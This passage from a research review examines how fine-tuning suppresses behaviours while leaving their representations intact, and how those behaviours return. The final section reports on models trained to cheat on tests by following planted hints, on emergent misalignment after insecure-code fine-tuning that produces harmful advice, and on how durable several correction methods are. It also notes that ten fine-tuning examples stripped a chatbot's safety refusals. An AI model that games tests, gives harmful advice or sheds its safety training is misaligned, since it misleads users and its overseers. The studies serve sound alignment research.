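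This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a network learns to predict the next token in example texts. It uses no rewards, so it has no critic or reward model. The fast change in output and the slow change in representations both happen inside the policy, so they don't correspond to a value estimate and a habit.

### A grammar in miniature

The grammar is a version of the Random Hierarchy Model, which *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced. Its rules expand each symbol into a group of lower-level symbols, much as a sentence divides into phrases and a phrase into words. This invented example has two levels of rules:

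| Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| S | A B | B B |
| T | B A | A A |
| A | x y | z x |
| B | y y | x z |

The grammar builds a sequence by replacing S or T with one of its pairs, then replacing each A and B with one of its own pairs. For example, S might become A B, then x y y y. The full grammar allows 16 sequences. Without the deleted rules, only x y y y and y y x y remain.

The pairs "x y" and "z x" are synonyms because both stand for A. A fine-tuned network can stop writing "z x" and still represent it as A. To test for this, a researcher can start a sequence with "z x". If the network still represents the pair as A, it should continue with "y y", because the only kept rule that starts with A is S → A B. If it no longer connects "z x" with A, it has no basis for choosing between "y y" and "x y".

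The main experiments used four levels of rules, 24 symbols, and 6, 8 or 10 rules for each symbol at each level. With 6 rules, the full grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences of 16 tokens, and deleting half the rules leaves about 344 million. The remaining sequences were all valid before fine-tuning, so the networks had no new rules to learn. The deleted rules never appeared in the fine-tuning examples, but nothing in the training explicitly penalised them.

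### Three measurements

Luo and colleagues tracked three things during fine-tuning:

- What the network writes. At each checkpoint it wrote 8,192 sequences, and the researchers worked out which rules it had used. Before fine-tuning, about half were rules marked for deletion.
- Whether it still represents the deleted rules. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from a text on the way to a prediction. The researchers replaced one pair in a sequence with a deleted synonym, such as "x y" with "z x", and compared the two representations. A similarity near 1 means that the network still treats the synonyms alike.
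- Whether it can use the deleted rules in context. The researchers gave the network text that contained deleted rules and measured how well it predicted a final token that followed the kept rules.

The networks' use of deleted rules fell from about half to nearly zero. The lowest-level rules disappeared first and the top-level ones last. Meanwhile, the similarity between synonyms stayed close to 1, and the networks kept using deleted rules in context to predict the final token almost as well as possible.

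The similarity fell only much later, at about the same time for every level the researchers measured. The networks' ability to use deleted rules in context declined with it. Some runs lasted 10 million steps, ten times as long as the original training on the smallest grammar. The pattern was the same for all three grammar sizes, with four networks for each.

The result also held under a different measure. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify symbols from the representations of kept rules, then tested it on those of deleted rules. It identified the deleted rules' symbols well until the same late stage.

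### Steady pushes and random steps

Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two parts of each weight update. The first is the average push from the training examples, which makes the deleted rules less likely with each batch because they never appear in the data. The second is noise, which arises because each batch is a different random sample. The researchers hypothesize that the average push neither protects nor damages the representations of the deleted rules, so only the accumulated noise wears them away.

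Their training algorithm, Adam, rescales updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, at every step. If the updates keep pointing the same way, a weight moves about η × t in t steps. If their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the weight typically ends up only about η × √t from where it started. Over 10,000 steps, that is about 100η instead of 10,000η.

The time needed to move a given distance D follows directly:

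steady push: η × t = D, so t = D/η

noise: η × √t = D, so t = (D/η)²

Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time that suppression takes and quadruples the time before the representations are lost. Suppose, for illustration, that these times are 100 and 100,000 steps at some starting rate:

| Learning rate | Output suppressed after | Representations lost after | Steps in between |
|---|---|---|---|
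| Ten times higher | 10 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Starting rate | 100 | 100,000 | 99,900 |
| Halved | 200 | 400,000 | 399,800 |
| Ten times lower | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,999,000 |

A low learning rate extends the period in which the model no longer shows the old behaviour but its representations of that behaviour are intact. A developer who uses a low rate and stops training as soon as the outputs look right will probably stop within this period.

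A lower learning rate also preserves more if training continues until the steady push has moved the weights just as far. Halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed, but reduces the movement due to noise from η√t to (η/2)√(2t), or by about 29%.

### Two tests of the explanation

Luo and colleagues tested the scaling with three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The suppression curves lined up when the researchers multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate, but the representation curves lined up only when they multiplied it by the rate squared. Later in training, the weights' distance from their original values also grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as expected from random movement.

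In the second test, training no longer pushed down wrong tokens whose scores were already more than 8 units below the top score. Tokens that far below are less than about 1/3000 as likely as the top choice. The use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed along the same curve as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

Rules at higher levels took longer to disappear, which is harder to explain. The suppression time grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept for each symbol and ℓ is the level. With three rules kept for each symbol, the top level should take about 5.2 times as long as the lowest. Luo and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the network keeps its old representations fixed and adjusts only how it reads them.

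They checked the assumption with a simplified version of the network that could change only in a straight line from its starting point. Its lowest-level rules began to disappear at the predicted time, but its higher-level rules took longer to do so than in the full network. Nobody has yet explained, therefore, why the formula fits the higher levels.

The time needed for original learning grew much more steeply with level. For level ℓ, from level 2 up, it grew as m^(ℓ+1), where m is the full number of rules for each symbol. With six rules, learning level 4 should take 36 times as long as learning level 2, whereas suppressing level 4 after half the rules are deleted should take only 3 times as long as suppressing level 2. The researchers think suppression is faster because the network can reuse representations it already has.

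The two-rate model of reaching also predicts that old learning survives a change in output, but in that model the error gradually removes what was learned. In these networks, noise removes it even after the error is almost gone.

### Two ways to change the slow loss

Engineers often add a rule that moves the weights independently of the examples. Weight decay shrinks them towards zero, while another method pulls them back towards their pretrained values:

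weight decay: θ ← θ − ηλ × θ

pull towards pretraining: θ ← θ + ηλ × (θ₀ − θ)

Here θ is a weight, θ₀ is its value before fine-tuning, λ is the strength of the rule, and η is the learning rate. Acting alone, either rule brings the weights near its target in about 1/(ηλ) steps. For example, with η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps.

Neither rule changed how quickly Luo and colleagues' networks stopped using the deleted rules. Weight decay made the networks lose the representations sooner, provided that 1/(ηλ) was shorter than the time noise would have taken. When decay determines how long this takes, halving the learning rate should double the time, not quadruple it.

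A weak pull towards the pretrained weights delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong one kept them intact for the whole run. This helps protect wanted abilities, but it would also protect whatever supports an unwanted behaviour.

### Fast relearning, but no return on cue

Luo and colleagues then took networks from different stages of fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules the network used at a given level, close to their original share of 50%.

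When retraining began after suppression but before the slow loss, the networks relearned levels 2 to 4 much faster than a new network learned them, and the speedup was largest at the top level. When retraining began at the latest stage, only the top level was still relearned faster than in a new network, and the other three levels took longer. These results come from a single run.

Relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less likely. The lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because a new network learns it in very few steps. Slow relearning therefore does not prove erasure in these networks, just as it does not in Bouton's animals.

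The researchers also tried to bring the deleted rules back without retraining. They gave each network the first half of a sequence written in the full grammar, so that about half its rules were deleted ones, and let the network write the rest. The network usually chose a suitable continuation, so it could interpret the deleted rules, but nearly all the rules it used within the second half were still the kept ones.

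Intact representations therefore don't prove that a behaviour is latent. Another prompt might have revived the deleted rules, but this experiment shows only that the networks could interpret those rules and quickly relearn most of them.

### From grammar to French

Luo and colleagues repeated the measurements with natural language. They trained a transformer with about 34 million weights on web documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French. They used machine translation to supply the missing versions. They then fine-tuned the model on English alone.

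Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. To test its representations, the researchers shuffled the middle words of French sentences. A model that can still represent the meaning of French should represent the original and shuffled versions differently. The two representations became much more similar only after step 100. Until then, a French passage also helped the model predict the English sentence that followed.

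When retrained on both languages from step 100, the model recovered its French almost at once. When retraining started from step 1,000 or later, recovery took much longer, almost as long as for a model that had only ever learned English. Much of the loss therefore happened between steps 100 and 1,000, within the first 1% of a fine-tuning run that was as long as the original training. With ordinary text, the slow loss can happen early enough to matter in practice.

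Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, and so did a model trained on English and Turkish, which have much less grammar in common. Weight decay can't explain the loss, because at the strength used it would need about 167,000 steps to act, and models trained without it showed the same pattern. However, these models were fine-tuned at only one learning rate, so the evidence for the scaling laws comes from the artificial grammar alone.

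### Larger models and the learning rate

The largest models that Luo and colleagues tested were two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned both on Python files rewritten to use only one style of indentation or one way of inserting values into text, without changing what the programs did. They report a similar separation between output and representations, but only "in limited cases".

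*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) gives partial support for the effect of the learning rate. It compared versions of four models, each with about a billion weights, that fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. The versions trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities, and their representations had changed less.

But in the model that Rofin and colleagues examined most closely, much of the change in the representations came early in fine-tuning. The two studies may have measured different things. Rofin and colleagues measured how far the main directions in the representations had rotated, while the grammar experiments tested whether synonyms were still represented alike. A network could rotate all its representations early on and still represent synonyms alike.

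Other evidence suggests that a lower learning rate can do more damage to a model's existing abilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a 14-billion-weight model scored 64.2% on a test of following instructions before fine-tuning. After one pass through the data, it scored 54.3% at the higher of two learning rates and 40.5% at the lower one. A second pass at the lower rate brought it almost level with the model trained at the higher rate on familiar reasoning problems, but its instruction score was still only 41.6%. A poorer fit to the data therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

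Test scores like these measure only the output, so the lower-rate model could have kept good representations and still scored badly. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that standard scores could not show how completely training had removed something from a model, and measured the model's representations to distinguish reversible from irreversible forgetting.

### The 2023 idea of a thin wrapper

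Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already argued, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, that fine-tuning typically leaves old abilities intact and adds a thin "wrapper" around them. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count letters, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. Some of the fine-tuning examples had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could keep counting *a* and add one.

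When the network had learned this shortcut at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count a's. This is better evidence of a latent ability than fast relearning is, because the old skill came back without further training. However, the researchers had to search for the right neurons, so the result doesn't show that the skill would return in ordinary use.

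Jain and colleagues also retrained networks on the old task. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had often included counting b, and within about 3,000 if it had not. A comparison network that had never learned to count a needed about 4,500 steps, and learned to do so only at the higher of two learning rates.

They found savings in story writing too. They fine-tuned a small language model to stop writing plot twists, then trained it to write them again. The comparison model had never seen stories with twists in pretraining. With one of the fine-tuning methods, both models started from the same share of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model:

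| Steps of training on twists | Twists seen in pretraining, then suppressed | Never seen in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two-timescale account may explain why the old abilities survived so well. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their letter-counting networks for 10,000 steps at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, whereas Luo and colleagues kept the full rate for up to 10 million steps. If the same scaling law applies, noise at a hundredth of the rate would take 10,000 times as long to destroy the representations. Jain and colleagues also found that the higher of their two rates altered the old abilities more. The thin wrapper may therefore be an early stage of fine-tuning rather than its permanent result.

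### Models that revert towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how easily further training undoes fine-tuning. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity". In one test, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but lost that positivity faster during the negative training. The loss slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour.

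The researchers also saved each model at three stages of fine-tuning and trained each version to imitate another. In all 27 comparisons, the training error was lower when a later version imitated an earlier one than the other way round, though some of the differences were tiny.

Ji and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to dataset size. Under their assumptions, a small amount of new training changes a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data would change about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which is consistent with this explanation. But the proof assumes a particular distribution of the data, and the researchers did not test elasticity throughout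 pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the rebound works in both directions. Models that had learned to give safe answers lost this behaviour quickly when trained on unsafe answers, and models that had learned harmful behaviour lost it quickly when trained on harmless examples. The rebound was faster when the first fine-tuning had used narrow data, such as refusals that all followed one template.

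Huang and colleagues also tested for savings, meaning faster relearning. After the second round of training, they picked versions whose behaviour was back near its starting level and repeated the first round. Versions with more training in the first round relearned faster, although all of them began the repeat with similar scores. Pretraining alone can't account for that difference, so the first fine-tuning must have left a trace that the scores did not show.

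Reversion is compatible with the grammar results. The deleted rules did not come back while fine-tuning on the restricted grammar continued, whereas the rebounds followed a change of training data. The new data need not oppose the earlier training. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, ordinary instruction data also made models less safe. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) similarly found that later harmless fine-tuning can remove a trained behaviour without damaging a model's other abilities.

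### Beyond deleted rules and supervised training

Deleting rules is an unusually clean kind of fine-tuning. When Luo and colleagues instead replaced the rules at one level with new random ones, the networks adjusted quickly at first but then took much longer to relearn the affected levels. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) also describes two speeds of change in models that learn new facts, with a fast, reversible shift that hides old facts and a slower erosion of individual ones.

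It is also unclear how far the scaling laws apply to reinforcement learning, a question Luo and colleagues leave for future work. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs kept more of their earlier abilities than models that reached similar performance on the new task through supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions that change the model's outputs as little as possible. If the same tendency protects unwanted abilities, correcting a model with rewards could leave more of the old behaviour intact than correcting it with examples.

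To find out, researchers could suppress the same behaviour with both methods, at several learning rates, and continue training long after it disappears from the outputs. They would need to measure the representations during training and retrain copies of the model saved at each stage.

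## Continual learning: forgotten tasks that return

In continual learning, a network trains on one task after another, usually without seeing the earlier data again. Its performance on an old task often collapses as it learns a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even if nothing in the new training penalises doing the old task well, because both tasks use the same weights.

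Performance on a forgotten task sometimes returns after very little retraining, or without any retraining on that task. This resembles recovery in animals, but networks have no true counterpart to spontaneous recovery, which requires only time. An idle network's weights don't change, so it will behave the same after a year in storage. *ConFER* (2024), a model of fear extinction, does show fear returning over 21 simulated days, but it was programmed to weaken the link between the context and extinction over time.

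### Two weights on every connection

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave each connection in a small network two weights, which are added together. The slow weight holds long-term knowledge. The fast weight changes more quickly in response to the same errors, but shrinks by 1% after every update.

In one experiment, a network learned 100 random pairings of inputs and outputs, then five new pairings, which damaged the old ones. The network was then retrained on only some of the original 100. Early in this retraining, the omitted pairings improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when only ten were retrained.

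This happens because each pairing is spread over many connections. Learning the five new pairings moved those connections away from their old values, and correcting the error on any old pairing tends to move them part of the way back. Hinton and Plaut compare this to correcting photos from an out-of-focus camera, where one blurred photo and its sharp original show how to correct all the others.

They calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network, with random disturbances to its weights and inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Correcting one pairing then helps another about a quarter as much as direct training would. The overlap between two inputs counts twice, since it affects both how much of a correction carries over and how likely the two errors are to be in the same direction. Retraining k pairings therefore improves an untrained pairing, relative to a retrained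 one, by:

0.25 × k / (1 + 0.25 × (k − 1))

This is 0.25 for one retrained pairing, 0.77 for ten and 0.94 for fifty. The benefit shrinks as retraining continues and disappears for two pairings whose inputs don't overlap.

This is a form of savings that extends to material nobody retaught. It doesn't require fast weights, as Hinton and Plaut point out, but fast weights make the restoration temporary. The fast weights cancel recent changes in the slow weights, and the newer pairings return as the fast weights decay. In the two-rate model of reaching, a fast process similarly masks a slow one. The decay depends on activity in both models. A fast weight loses half its value after about 69 updates but doesn't decay while the network is idle.

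Hinton and Plaut predicted the same effect in people who learn two unrelated sets of associations together and then rehearse only one, but they knew of no well-controlled study of it. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016), Ba, Hinton and colleagues later used fast weights as a temporary memory for recent events.

*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) explores the idea that forgotten material is still present. It trained a one-layer network to classify handwritten digits and then clothes, after which the network failed on the digits. The trained weights can be written as a sum of contributions from every training example, so the digits' contributions were still there, and reactivating them restored the network's ability to classify digits. However, a network normally stores only the total, so this method requires a separate record of the contributions.

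### Documents that come round again

A language model can also begin to recover a forgotten document before it is trained on that document again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, on the openings of 100 news articles. They made ten updates on each article before moving to the next, and repeated the whole sequence five times.

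In the first round, the model's predictions of article 1 got worse as training moved on to other articles. In the second round, they got worse until about article 60 and then improved. By the time article 1 returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. It had never seen two articles together, so it could not have learned their order from the text. When the researchers shuffled the other articles in each round, the predictions kept getting worse until article 1 returned.

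Larger models recovered more. Recovery rose sharply between the models with 160 million and 410 million weights, and the largest model had 2.8 billion. Untrained networks showed a weaker effect, which was noticeable only with at least eight layers and representations of at least 512 numbers. More updates per article strengthened the recovery, while longer articles and freezing more layers weakened it. The effect therefore seems to depend on how well the model fits each article before moving to the next.

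Yang and colleagues propose that neighbouring articles develop similar representations. Training on an article helped the previous one nearly as much as the next one, so the model had not simply learned what came next. The last layer's weights also moved in a spiral, turning once per round. Just before an article returned, the weights were close to where they had been when the model last trained on it.

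A toy model shows how neighbours could become similar. In a simplified form, p is an article's slowly learned representation, and w is a fast-changing state that all the articles share:

p ← p + α × (w − p)

w ← p

When training reaches an article, w still holds the previous article's representation. The new article's representation moves a small step, α, towards w, and then w jumps to the new article's representation. Over many rounds, this brings the representations of consecutive articles closer together and arranges them in a ring.

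Suppose the representations of 100 articles are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The error on article 1 grows with the distance between its representation and w. That distance is 0 just after training on article 1, reaches 2 after article 51, and falls to 0.06 after article 100. The toy model doesn't explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in image models.

This return comes from training on the neighbouring articles and would stop if training stopped, so it differs from spontaneous recovery, though the two look alike on a graph. Renewal is a closer match, because the model's old learning returns when its weights approach an earlier state. But in renewal an animal returns to an earlier place, whereas here nothing in the model's input marks the return.

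Other work on returning tasks has found savings or slower forgetting:

- *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) found that a network relearned an extinguished association faster than it had first learned it.
- *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) switched an agent back and forth between two small grid worlds. The agent forgot and relearned the first task every time, but in six runs it took longer to forget as training went on. In other runs the cycle stayed regular.
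- *Neural Subspace Reallocation* (2026) saved small sets of add-on weights from earlier tasks. When five tasks returned in a cycle, the network needed an average of 1.3 batches of examples to regain 97% of its original accuracy, compared with 13.3 without the saved weights. Most of these savings therefore came from a store that a network doesn't normally have.

### Lost access to intact knowledge

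A model may fail a task even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's knowledge from its task alignment, which is its ability to apply that knowledge as the task requires. They call a loss of alignment without a loss of knowledge "spurious forgetting".

Researchers trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about those people. Next it learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

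To find out whether the model had lost the old knowledge, the researchers retrained saved versions of it on half of the old questions and tested each version on the other half. Accuracy on that second half was nearly 100% for the version saved after 150 updates and 96% for the one saved at the end of the new task. The retraining had not included those answers, so the model must have kept them.

As in Hinton and Plaut's network, retraining on part of the old material restored the rest. But the cause is probably different here, because all the questions required the same way of answering. The first 150 updates changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question training, which suggests that they undid that training.

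Sometimes far less retraining than half the old questions is enough. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained chatbot, on ten examples that gave it a new, wholly obedient identity. Its rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. The biographies are still better evidence of surviving knowledge, because ten examples might teach a model to refuse almost from scratch but could not teach it thousands of birthdays.

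Zheng and colleagues then tried to prevent the loss by freezing the model's lower layers, where the damage seemed to begin:

| Training on the new people | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the weight change | 23% | 99.4% |
| Seven lower layers frozen, stopped early | 44% | 99.9% |
| 20% of old questions kept in training | 77% | 99.9% |
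| 50% of old questions kept in training | 81% | 99.9% |

Freezing was the best method that used no old data, but replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, worked much better. Freezing too much can also hurt performance. When another model was trained on a series of edited facts, freezing one or two layers after the first set raised its success rate from 62% to about 71%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51%.

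Replay also helps in reinforcement learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked how much ability language models lost and did not regain while training on mathematics or coding, and found that replay reduced this loss.

### Facts that return while the model learns other facts

Zheng and colleagues had to retrain the model on old questions to restore the rest, but Palit and colleagues found a case in which old facts returned without such retraining. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, and drew each group's hometowns, employers and other details from a separate list. They then taught it only about new people, whose details came from B's list.

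Recall of the facts about A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, then slowly declined. When the new people's details came from both lists, recall of A and B declined steadily, without the collapse and recovery.

The collapse happens because questions about different people have much in common. Suppose that a share α of each question's representation is the same for everyone. Learning the new facts then moves the internal state h for every old fact in the same direction:

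change in h = −α × average error signal from the new facts

At first, all the new errors push the model towards answers from B's list, so it gives fewer answers from A's. This shift leaves the differences between the old facts mostly intact.

Recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each internal state to a fixed length, here 1. Suppose the part of a state that identifies one person has length 1 and the shared shift is at right angles to it. After rescaling, a shift of 3 shrinks the identifying part from 1 to 1/√(1² + 3²), or about 0.32. This does no harm while the model still gets the new facts wrong. Once it starts to get them right, the shift leaves too little of the detail it needs to tell the new people apart, so training reduces the shift, which also lets the model recall the old facts again.

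Subtracting the shared change from the model's output scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In a simpler network without normalisation, the old facts never recovered.

The researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model that had learned its old facts from ordinary text. Its recall of those facts collapsed and then recovered when it learned random details about invented people, but did not recover when it learned who makes various real products. The shift remained useful for the product facts because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer. Removing the largest shared direction from each weight update restored most of the hidden facts in both cases, while removing a random direction did not.

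Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways. Still, this is a clear example of old learning that returns without being retaught. It resembles spontaneous recovery only in that the old facts are absent from training throughout. Their return depends on further training, so if a developer stopped training when performance on the old facts was lowest, those facts would stay hidden however long the model was stored.

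### When a newer strategy stops paying

Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues found resurgence in students, but no one seems to have published a test of it in a neural-network agent or a language model.

The nearest direct test used a different kind of artificial learner. Falligant, Klapes and Hagopian (2022), in *Modeling resurgence with an evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics*, simulated organisms whose possible behaviours compete and change through a process modelled on natural selection. They rewarded one behaviour, then rewarded a different one instead. When they later reduced the reward for the second behaviour, the first returned, and it returned more strongly after larger reductions.

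A follow-up, *Examining Resurgence and Repetition with the Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics*, repeated the procedure with 30 simulated organisms. Resurgence occurred in 156 of 180 repetitions (87%) and generally did not get stronger with repetition.

The simple actor-critic rules also predict resurgence, but its size depends on the learning rates. In the author's calculation, an agent has preferences of 4 for a newer response, 1 for an old one and 0 for one that was never rewarded, so it chooses the old response 4.7% of the time. The critic's value estimate is 1 when the newer response stops being rewarded. With the original learning rates of 0.25 for the critic and 0.05 for the policy, the prediction error fades early and the old response rises only to about 5.5% of choices. With the rates swapped, the old response rises to about a third of choices. The never-rewarded response also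 rises, from 1.7% to about 20%, so a real experiment would need such a response as a control to separate resurgence from general exploration.

The evidence for renewal is more direct. *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* (2024) trained a deep reinforcement-learning agent in one simulated context and extinguished its behaviour in another. The behaviour returned when the agent went back to the first context. "Remapping" here means a change in the internal activity that represents places.

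An abandoned strategy may not return even when it would work again. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, studied an agent that played the card game Slay the Spire 2. It had taken a card called Forgotten Ritual about three-quarters of the times it was offered. After a rule change made the card harder to use, that rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero.

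When the researchers restored the old rule, the agent was offered the card 156 times and never took it. With more training it began taking the card again, but it needed 400 to 500 million decisions to reach about half its former rate. Recovery began only because the game sometimes gave the agent the card without offering a choice. An agent can't discover that an option has improved if it never tries it, just as a language model can't learn from answers it never writes.

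This was not a test of resurgence, because the old option improved while the agent's newer choices did not get worse. It also does not rule out savings, because the researchers compared how quickly the agent resumed using the card with how quickly it had abandoned the card, not with how quickly it had first learned to use it.

### A correct answer that returns in conversation

A chatbot can lose and regain an answer without any change to its weights. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) first checked that a model could answer a factual question worded two ways. They then pushed a false answer for up to four turns. As soon as the model accepted it, they saved the conversation and continued separate copies in different ways.

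For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, they compared four histories in 46 such cases, always ending with the same question:

| What remained of the conversation | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the pressure and the false answer | 16 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

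In another 47 cases, the model had accepted the false answer after milder disagreement. It answered 24 correctly when asked again immediately and 33 after five neutral exchanges, compared with 39 in a fresh conversation.

In the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested, however, the benefit of a neutral history was not statistically reliable. Across 87 cases, models run by outside providers gave 79 correct answers with the full history and 75 in a fresh conversation, so a fresh start brought no general benefit.

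The return in a fresh conversation most closely resembles renewal, since only the context has changed. The improvement after neutral exchanges looks like spontaneous recovery, but it is caused by added text rather than the passage of time. If the user waited a week before asking again, the model would receive the same text as before.

Starting a new conversation also discards useful corrections. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that checked any changed answer in two fresh conversations. The rule eliminated the two cases out of 200 in which a false answer had persisted, but it also reduced correct answers after genuine corrections from 163 out of 200 to none. The study shows that the models can accept a false answer without losing the true one, but it doesn't show how they store facts.

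### Losing the ability to learn

The opposite danger is loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Wang, Guo and colleagues saw this in an early version of their card-playing agent, which had trained with large updates. Nearly half its units were almost inactive, and it learned new targets far less well than an untrained network did. Later agents, trained with much smaller updates, showed no signs of this after billions of decisions. A network that has lost plasticity might relearn an old task slowly even if much of the original learning had survived.

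## Suppressed misbehaviour in language models under further training

After correcting a language model, developers usually train it further, for example on mathematics or coding, and people who download an open model often fine-tune it again. A network can recover forgotten facts while learning new ones, so a behaviour that a developer has trained away might also return, even if the later examples never contain it.

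In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave, corrected them by several methods, then trained them further and measured how much of the misbehaviour came back.

### Planted hints and insecure code

The first kind of misbehaviour was cheating on multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained models on 2,000 questions, four-fifths of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had given the answer as E. In the example answers, the reasoning started normally, turned to the hint partway through and ended with the wrong letter.

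To measure cheating, the researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly without a hint and counted how often it switched to the planted answer when they added the hint. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion weights, switched 70.3% of the time after being trained to cheat. It had switched 26.1% of the time before that training, which makes any later return of the cheating harder to interpret.

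The second kind had no specific trigger. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested expired medicines to someone who was bored. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general misbehaviour emergent misalignment. Another language model judged 29.5% of the answers to be misaligned.

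### Starting in the middle of a bad answer

He and colleagues compared three main ways to correct the cheating. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each with honest reasoning and the right answer. In GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, the model earned 1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one. The third method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), adds a new kind of starting point to GRPO:

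1. Before the correction, the researchers collect bad answers from the misbehaving model.
2. They cut each answer off at a random point, for instance just after the reasoning has noticed the hint.
3. The model then writes several continuations from that point, as well as several complete answers from the beginning.
4. Training scores only the newly written text, and compares each continuation with others from the same point.

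PEARL gives a model practice at abandoning cheating answers it has begun. Ordinary GRPO provides almost none once the model has mostly stopped cheating, because the model then rarely begins such an answer.

The benefit of PEARL probably depends on the model trying out its own ways of recovering, not only on seeing the beginnings of bad answers. In a supervised version, a fixed sentence of regret and a good answer followed each cut-off text. After this training, GPT-OSS-20B followed 8.4% of hints, compared with 5.9% after plain supervised training, and the correction was no more durable.

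### How much hint-following returned

The researchers gave the corrected models one of two kinds of further training. One was harmless, with 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The other repeated the original cheating examples. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average rates of hint-following over three runs were:

| Correction | Straight after correction | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
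|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL gave the lowest rate at every stage. These percentages come from small counts, because the test had 200 questions and included only the little over half that the model got right without a hint. After the reasoning examples, the PEARL model followed about five hints per run, up from two, and the supervised model followed about twelve, up from seven.

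The comparison also looks different in terms of odds, the number of times a model follows a hint for each time it doesn't. By the author's calculation, the reasoning examples roughly doubled the odds whichever method had corrected the model. The cheating examples multiplied them by about 9 after supervised training, 8 after GRPO and 14 after PEARL. Someone using the PEARL model would still get fewer wrong answers because it started with a lower rate of hint-following, but there is little sign here that PEARL slowed the behaviour's return.

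### Broad misalignment

The researchers had no particular trigger to target in the model trained on insecure code, so they corrected it with 500 general questions about safety. They then trained it again on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code, the number that had originally made it misaligned. The GRPO and PEARL figures below are for versions that began with a short round of supervised training, called a warm-up.

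| Model before the new insecure code | Misaligned answers at the start | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Corrected by supervised training | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
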